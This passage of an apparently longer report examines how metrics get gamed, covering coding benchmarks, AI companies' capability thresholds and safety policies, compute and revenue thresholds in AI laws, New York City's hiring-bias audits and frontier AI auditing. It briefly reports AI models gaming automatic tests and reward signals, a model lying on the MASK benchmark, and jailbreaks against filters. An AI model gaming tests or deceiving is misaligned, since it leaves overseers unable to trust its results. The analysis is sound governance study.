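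Office politics may still matter among people. Training keeps whatever changes earn more reward, whereas a teacher under pressure to raise test scores also has a conscience and colleagues who might object. The example also suggests that developers should avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, much as Davies advised against punishing bad figures. Developers can keep learning from the reasoning only if the model loses nothing by being open.

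### The case for automatic scores

Automatic tests became popular for good reasons. As METR points out, researchers can reuse them on every new model, they run quickly, and nobody has to review the results by hand. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 150 tasks, producing 750 patches, and repeated this at every setting for how long the model reasons. A maintainer who spent 20 minutes on each patch would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to judge one model at one setting.

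Tests are also more consistent than people. The maintainers turned down 32% of patches that their own projects had already merged, whereas a test gives nearly the same result every time. Tests are harder to sway, too. A maintainer may go easy on a friend or distrust anything written by a machine, which is why METR had to hide who wrote each patch. A test can be unfair, but others can find and prove the unfairness. OpenAI's engineers could point to the line that demanded `get_annotation`, but nobody can point to the equivalent in a visitor's vote or a maintainer's dislike of a patch. Human opinion didn't protect Chatbot Arena from gaming either, though picking the best of many results would inflate a noisy automatic score in the same way.

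These arguments are strongest when the decision depends on comparing models. Between the two versions of FrontierCode, the top two models kept their places, and the only large change of rank was SWE-2's fall from third to sixth. The scores changed far more, with Kimi K3 losing over half of its 44.2%. The German banks' risk models were likewise better at ranking borrowers than at predicting defaults. A company choosing between two coding agents can therefore learn something from a benchmark even if half the patches that pass wouldn't satisfy a maintainer. But a company deciding whether to merge an agent's patches without review needs to know how many are good, and a company that will add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability needs to know whether the model has reached it.

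For decisions of that kind, developers could keep the automatic tests and have maintainers review a random sample of the patches that pass, without knowing which model wrote them. The reviews would show roughly how far to discount the score, and developers could repeat them with a new sample for each generation of models. METR needed only four maintainers to do this for five models.

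## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a policy or law requires specified safeguards. Suppose a company fears that a future model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company writes down that ability and the protections it would require, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Its staff test each new model, and someone then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put the protections in place before releasing the model or training a stronger one.

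Like the education authority's rule about head teachers, a capability threshold ties a costly decision to a test, but the authority has a definite number to apply. A model can answer every question in a quiz on laboratory methods and still be no use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying, so deciding whether it has crossed the threshold takes judgement. The people who make that judgement usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

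### From a fixed line to an executive decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It specified ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above for later. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

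Parts of version 1 came close to being a rule. For example, one trigger was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could act on its own. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found four lapses, listed in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field could not establish the safety margin that the policy required.

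Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better record-keeping. Replacing the tasks looks like a sensible departure from protocol, as with the New York inspector and the pressure sore. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a model can look safer than it is if testers haven't drawn out its full abilities.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff wrote a report arguing that a new model was still far enough below each threshold. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decided whether the argument was good enough. A commenter on an online forum objected that the thresholds now depended on the judgement of two executives with strong reasons to release the model. Another replied that version 1 hadn't fixed its tests in advance either,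 and that the executives could only reject staff's conclusion that a model was below a threshold. The first commenter withdrew part of the criticism but still thought that version 1 had at least aimed at a definite trigger, and suspected that Anthropic had been making rough estimates of the risk all along.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out had required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3 of its policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

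### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the writing of version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains why he wanted to replace the earlier design.

Karnofsky worried most about the next thresholds up. Staff generally understood that reaching them would oblige Anthropic to protect its model weights against government-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Anyone who declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would in effect be declaring a pause that competitors would not join. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities",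 although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This is close to what Campbell's law predicts. Karnofsky had been pushing to change the policy for a year, so he isn't neutral, but he was describing a bias in his own area of work, which gives his account some credibility.

Karnofsky also warns that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. Anthropic's security work had a milder version of this problem. To meet ASL-3, the company concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make a model's very large weight files harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

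Staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that less demanding standard without the network limits. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders.

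### The grey zone

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting. Karnofsky thinks this failed because of a "grey zone" in which nobody can show whether the risk is low or high. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from a 1% to a 40% chance that a model would enable a novice to build a weapon. A company required to prove the model safe couldn't do so, nor could it persuade a sceptical government that the model is dangerous.

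Anthropic's models entered this zone for biological weapons. When announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that the models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and arrived after more powerful models were available.

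When the evidence is weak, the decision depends on whether someone has to prove safety or prove danger, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. In May 2025 Anthropic required proof of safety and, without it, added the ASL-3 protections, which it could do without pausing. The same caution at the next threshold would have meant a pause. Karnofsky expected that outsiders would see a pause on such weak evidence as a false alarm, and that rivals would use it to raise money and recruit.

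### A partial success

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one achievement. It made Claude more resistant to *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Researchers prioritized building filters, known as classifiers, for chemical and biological weapons, largely because ASL-3 required strong protection. The filters also needed cooperation from people across the company. Engineers had to run them efficiently inside the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and partners who sold access to Claude had to install them too. Everyone knew the company had publicly declared this goal, so anyone who got in the way had to explain themselves.

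Karnofsky is not sure that the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He estimated that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, a minor obstacle for anyone serious about building a weapon, though he admitted that he had spent perhaps five hours on the question. Their disagreement is partly about the standard of success, since filters that only slow an expert may still stop an impulsive amateur.

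Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak goal fit that description, but protection against governments did not. Anthropic could have guaranteed its compliance by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and rewrote the policy instead.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company will keep its ASL-3 protections, but protecting model weights against governments is now an industry-wide recommendation. Its main argument is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

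| Version | How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold | What it promised if safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | Test results, interpreted by staff | A pause in training or a delay in release |
| 2 (2024) | Two executives judge a report by staff | Interim safeguards or a pause |
| 3 (2026) | The company's own determination | No pause, but a published account of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |

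Anthropic publishes that account in Risk Reports every three to six months. Unlike the documents that accompany each new model, these reports estimate the overall risk from its public models and any internal models that add significantly to that risk. Karnofsky thinks staff will find it easier to be honest in a report that triggers no drastic penalty.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic sets for itself and can change. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic planned to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough for readers to know what the company was claiming, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and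 declared success.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause. That month it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December.

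### Broken promises and self-assessment

Critics objected more to what Anthropic's staff had said about earlier versions of the policy than to the reasoning behind version 3. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that only a lazy reader could miss them. Habryka reports more than a dozen conversations in which employees described the policy as binding. Hubinger replied that he had said where the lines were but had not said they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thought Hubinger's quotation was a poor example but agreed that staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

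Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's honesty in dropping a promise it wasn't going to keep. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, some in deciding whether to work there, and that the company should now speak of intentions instead of commitments. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company to face consequences for breaking its word. Otherwise, people will have less reason to trust the next promise, even from a company that means it.

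Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2 widened this to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They disliked version 3 at first, then came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would break or escape from. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

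Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports. Karnofsky argues in its defence that a reviewer would gain great influence from seeing secret evidence that nobody else could check, and that reviewers with no social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff are hard to find. Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help independent review organisations develop. It could also have made promises that are easy to keep and leave less to its own judgement, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal.

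Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also warned that without a threshold that stops development, danger may rise gradually, with no single moment that alarms people. Karnofsky's case for version 3 doesn't remove this problem. The heavy penalty that tempted staff to deny a danger also gave them a reason to prepare for it, and a milder penalty weakens both effects.

### Disputed wording at OpenAI and xAI

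OpenAI kept its fixed thresholds, and in February 2026 it had to defend its reading of them. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to receive that rating. Critics understood the rating to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability for which it had no robust test.

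Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous. But even if OpenAI was sincere, its reading made the safeguards depend on something the company could not measure well. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and it decided for itself what the rule meant. A court or regulator would normally decide a dispute like this, but OpenAI's framework had no equivalent.

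Setting a precise limit did not prevent a breach at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. That model may have been more honest, but Manheim's airline example would also lead one to expect a score just inside the limit. The number did make the first breach easy for outsiders to spot, which OpenAI's wording would not have done.

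### A doubled pace of research

Anthropic's current policy sets out two ways to cross its AI research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI is a substantial cause of capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

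Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's later estimate was about 1.9 but allowed for as much as 3. He describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes" and says staff collect a lot of data and then go by feel. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he objected when Anthropic announced on 9 November that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not triggered the research threshold.

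A day later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows the use of expectations because, by the time a benchmark records faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

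The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's view of incentives. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required protections that he thought would take years to build. Nine months after dropping that requirement, Anthropic said publicly that it had crossed the threshold. But models had also improved a great deal in that time, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it might otherwise play down.

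Outside reviewers can now use Anthropic's own data to contradict it, though they are not fully independent of the company. METR was not paid to assess Mythos 5.2, so it avoided one of the pressures on Gujarat's private auditors. But METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### The 14-day wait

At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a much cruder rule. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. The wait applies whatever the tests find, so it gives nobody a reason to skew the results. Following the rule takes little judgment, although staff still have to decide when the 14 days begin and which research counts.

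The rule also becomes stricter as research speeds up. If a company finishes a new model every 70 days, a 14-day wait means its researchers use the previous model a fifth of the time. If it finishes one every 28 days, they use the previous model half the time. But the rule treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault.

Anthropic also used discretion. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model by six weeks, and that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause nine months earlier, in February, so no such promise required the delay.

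### Does the Iron Law explain any of this?

At Anthropic, people who feared a catastrophe wrote the rigid rules, and discretion suits the company. Many of the outsiders who care most about the danger want the rules back, because they don't trust anyone in the company's position to use discretion well. People who quote Pournelle to complain about crude metrics expect the opposite, that staff devoted to the organisation will impose rigid rules and staff devoted to the mission will defend judgement.

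The same sort of people also wrote the flexible version. Karnofsky had promoted strict thresholds before he joined Anthropic, and began pushing to replace them a month after he started full-time. He says that working with the policy showed him its flaws, though a sceptic could say that the job changed his mind. Even Habryka, a severe critic of the company, considers him consistent about how firm the commitments were. One person's history can't settle whether his job or the evidence mattered more, but it fits poorly with a theory in which one kind of person displaces another.

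Competition explains more. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate the cost. Any chief executive would face that pressure, even one devoted to safety.

Pournelle's law is a stronger objection to the argument that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do its safety research. If the mission requires the company to survive, almost anything that helps the company can count as serving the mission, much as the German Social Democrats came to treat their party as an end in itself. Outsiders can tell whether Anthropic is serving the mission or the company only when the two conflict. The six-week delay is a small example, since it sets Anthropic back against its rivals and no rule required it. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly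 that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company. Six weeks may not qualify, but an extension beyond January would be stronger evidence.

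## How AI laws become compliance procedures

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each decided what their own safety policies required. A law can give the final decision to a court or regulator instead. But a court may take years to rule, and until then the company's staff have to work out what the law requires. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers did this after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She concluded that courts eventually adopted the employers' interpretations of the law.

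### From a vague law to a grievance procedure

The process Edelman described begins with a law that names a goal without clearly defining it. The 1964 Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of one of her articles, the Act did not clearly define discrimination. Employers who wanted to comply therefore had no list of steps to follow.

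Employers turned to personnel managers, lawyers and consultants, who recommended measures that an organisation could show it had taken, such as writing a policy, opening an equal opportunity office or creating a procedure for hearing complaints. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced personnel practices at 52 organisations and found that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Once enough respectable employers had formal procedures, employers without them looked suspicious.

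*Symbolic compliance* consists of structures and documents that signal obedience to a law whether or not they advance its purpose. A complaints procedure, for example, protects employees if whoever hears the complaints can overrule a manager. Otherwise it protects only the employer, though it may look the same from outside.

In the last step, judges begin to treat such structures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law, although none of the anti-discrimination statutes required them. The law's meaning then comes partly from the organisations it regulates. Edelman called this legal endogeneity and set out the whole argument in *Working Law* (2016).

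### Policies that judges did not examine

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges relied on these structures more as they became more common. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether this affected who won. The sample was 1,024 randomly selected federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge had treated 45 kinds of structure. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a structure as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

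In a 2000 case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's harassment policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the man she was accusing, and it did not guarantee protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged both faults but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do." In a 1984 case, an appeals court accepted that a hospital had dismissed a man as part of a reduction in staff, although he was the only person to lose his job.

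Other judges examined employers' policies more closely. In 1986, a court ruled in favour of a woman whose employer, a power company, had refused to promote her because her husband worked there. The company cited its policy against employing relatives, but the court read the policy and found that her promotion would not have broken it and that the company had often ignored it for men.

Judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per case and examined 0.42, so they accepted about half of these without real scrutiny. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, but this doesn't prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who has already concluded that the employer should win may mention its policy only to fill out the opinion. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the court and the judge's politics, but nobody can control for what a judge privately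 thought of the evidence.

The link was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Sympathy with the people the law protects seems to have done little to stop judges from being reassured by a document.

Some structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research from 2006 that found that agreements setting goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management when employers had to answer for the results. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. The most effective approach was a target, which complicates the case against crude numbers.

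### Compliance staff and Pournelle's second group

Like the staff Pournelle described as devoted to the organisation itself, Edelman's compliance professionals write the rules and gain from having more of them. In a 1992 study with Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger, Edelman found that personnel and legal journals had greatly exaggerated the risk of lawsuits over unfair dismissal, which made the services of the journals' readers look more necessary.

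But writing the rules did not give these people control. Employers often set up equal opportunity offices without giving them real authority to change how managers behaved. Pournelle expected the people who write the rules to run the organisation, but here the people already running it could let others write the rules and carry on much as before.

Personnel managers' loyalties don't fit Pournelle's law well either. A manager who moves between companies and reads the profession's journals may care more about the profession than about any employer. Many also believed in equal opportunity. The sociologist Frank Dobbin, in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), credits personnel experts with keeping equal opportunity programmes going in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement. But even the most committed worked for employers who could satisfy a court with a policy and so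 had little legal reason to pay for anything more.

### Counting computation and revenue

People who write AI laws have tried to make clear who has to obey them, and most have used a criterion that an outsider can check.

| Law | Line | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
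| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) that the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

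6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the European line. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross the line, though its users might not notice any difference.

European lawmakers wrote in the Act's recitals that computation was one of several rough guides to a model's capabilities, and that the threshold should change as technology did. California's legislators asked a state department to review their definitions every year and to aim for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training a model. An expert's judgement of how dangerous a model is would struggle to meet any of these criteria, in the last case because the expert can't examine a model that hasn't been trained.

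Lawmakers chose revenue for a different reason, to spare small companies the cost of compliance. New York's legislature first passed a bill that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025. She presented the result as building on California's law to create a common benchmark for the two states.

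The amount of computation used in training also gives some indication of a developer's ability to pay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. But that cost keeps falling, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. Newer models also gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, which weakens the connection between training computation and capability. Revenue thresholds would exempt a company from the heavier duties in both states if it had raised $5 billion and spent most of it on training but had not yet sold anything.

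California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a badly placed threshold does less harm when the obligations it triggers are lighter.

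The EU allows exceptions to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act, and how many people and businesses use it. This is a nuanced metric because the annex gives no formula for combining the criteria. Even so, lawmakers included a numerical test by presuming that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it.

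The arrangement resembles an education authority that sends inspectors to schools on either side of a cut-off score. It works only if the Commission knows enough about models below the threshold to identify the dangerous ones, and their developers don't have to notify the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, but the scientists have to notice it first.

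These thresholds define who must comply more clearly than what compliance requires. A developer above the European threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a large developer in California must explain how it deals with catastrophic ones. Both duties leave compliance staff much to interpret, as the word "discrimination" did in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### How New York City measured hiring bias

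New York City's Local Law 144 turned a goal like that of the Civil Rights Act into a metric. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test such software for bias before using it and every year afterward, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

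The auditor mainly calculates an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 75 of 500 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

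Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City set no minimum, so under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and the audit need not cover bias against older or disabled applicants.

The city allows employers who use the same tool to rely on an audit of their combined data, which can hide bias completely. Suppose two employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. The first selects 40 men and 20 women, and the second selects 20 men and 40 women. Together they select 60 of each, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though women were selected at half the rate of men by the first employer and twice the rate by the second.

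The law also leaves employers to decide whether they have to measure bias. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's consumer and worker protection department defined narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit.

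In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, but others may not have used automated hiring tools or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. An outsider can't tell which, so the study could not estimate how many employers were violating the law.

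In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the state's auditors tested the city's helpline by calling about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

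Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement because few rejected candidates knew that software had scored them. Employers also had a reason to stay quiet, since publishing a bad ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination, while the fine was at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Fines could accumulate daily, but only if somebody noticed the violation. A cautious lawyer might have preferred to decide that a tool was not covered by the law, whatever the lawyer thought about discrimination.

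### Evaluation that the law already requires

Even an honestly calculated impact ratio would not show whether hiring had become fairer, because recruiters might have been more biased without the software. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that most AI evaluation has this gap. Benchmarks, audits and impact assessments describe a system, but only a comparison with people who are not using it can show what difference it makes.

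A trial in Colorado tested an AI assistant for officials handling benefit claims. The officials liked it and worked faster than officials had in the past, but no faster than a control group. The assistant may have made decisions more consistent between officials, which a user satisfaction survey would not have shown.

Ho and colleagues point out that American public law already authorizes agencies to demand tests like this. Since 1993, a law has required federal agencies to set goals, measure their results and report on them. Some agencies used the law for serious planning, and others treated it as paperwork. Because Congress linked the measures to budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could be sure of meeting.

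The Department of Homeland Security uses software to flag travellers and cargo as possible threats. The department reported that the software beat its target on every measure, including how much of the time it was running, how many shipments officers examined, the value of the drugs they seized and how many travellers they stopped from boarding. No measure covered how often the software was right. If it flagged twice as many innocent travellers, its results could look better because officers would stop more people from boarding.

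In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to decide new disability claims in 164 days but took 218 on average. It relaxed its target for 2025 to 215 days. The agency planned to speed up decisions with more automation but had no measure of the automated tools' accuracy.

This record also counts against Ho and colleagues' own proposal, since it shows what can happen when a law requires evaluation. They answer that evaluators need independence and money. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, had fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation. A small federal office that had run more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. Ho and colleagues would reserve randomised trials for high-stakes systems and use cheaper monitoring for the rest. They also want to ban contract terms that forbid testing. A law school nearly accepted such terms when it bought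 an AI product.

### Tests that stand in for agreed standards

A *technical standard*, such as a specification for a medical device, is a way of doing something that experts negotiate and a recognised body publishes. It can be as precise as any rule, unlike a standard in the sense of a norm that leaves the means open. In most industries, a test shows whether a product meets the technical standard.

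*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies have reversed this order. A company designs a test of fairness or child safety, for example, and presents the result as if it showed that the model met an agreed standard. The company can do this without any agreement on what fairness means, and without consulting experts on discrimination or the people the model affects. There are also so many tests that a company can choose the ones that suit it. Abdu and Jacobs add that producing tests on these subjects makes companies look like experts on them.

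This is close to the first steps of Edelman's account, with engineers in place of personnel managers. Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on statements by companies and officials. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic telling a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with testing aeroplanes and cars, and that it needed funding. They read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation and leaving it to technical experts. But it was also a fair description of the science, and quotations can't show how far lawmakers were misled.

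They propose settling the standard before designing the test, with domain experts and the public taking part. They don't expect this to remove the politics. Large companies have dominated technical standards committees too, and have sometimes supported complicated standards because smaller rivals could not afford to meet them.

### Bringing in outside auditors

Governments have begun to ask for outside audits of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*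 (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. This may only reflect a hurried timetable, since auditors can spend January learning how a company works. But Abdu and Jacobs warn about choosing auditors before setting standards, and an auditor who starts without agreed criteria will probably use the client's.

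In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose audits meant to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise". They would have auditors examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

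Labelling each audit with its level would help, because a clean report means little if readers don't know how thoroughly the auditor checked. The judge in the harassment case would have known from the label whether anyone had checked that employees could use the policy. But companies can also treat the label as a target, and if a law or an insurer requires only level one, they have little reason to pay for level two.

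Several other proposals from Brundage and colleagues address the pressures that corrupted Gujarat's pollution auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. The group also recommends exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors, as one already does for the firms that check American companies' accounts. It could send a second team to recheck a random sample of companies, much as pollution measurements were repeated in Gujarat.

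Deciding how much freedom to give auditors is harder. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process so that audits are comparable, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods and pursue whatever looks wrong. Australian nursing-home inspectors achieved a similar balance with 31 broad standards, which they had to discuss one by one. But they could visit a few thousand similar homes and learn from each other what "homelike" meant. AI auditors have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, and the technology changes between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

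Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models or insure against their failures, and might gain from a larger market for audits. Edelman's personnel managers had a similar interest in complaints procedures. Although such interests don't justify rejecting the proposal, they are a reason to judge audits by the problems they uncover, as the Comptroller's office did when it rechecked 32 companies, rather than by the number of companies audited.

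### When AI does the compliance work

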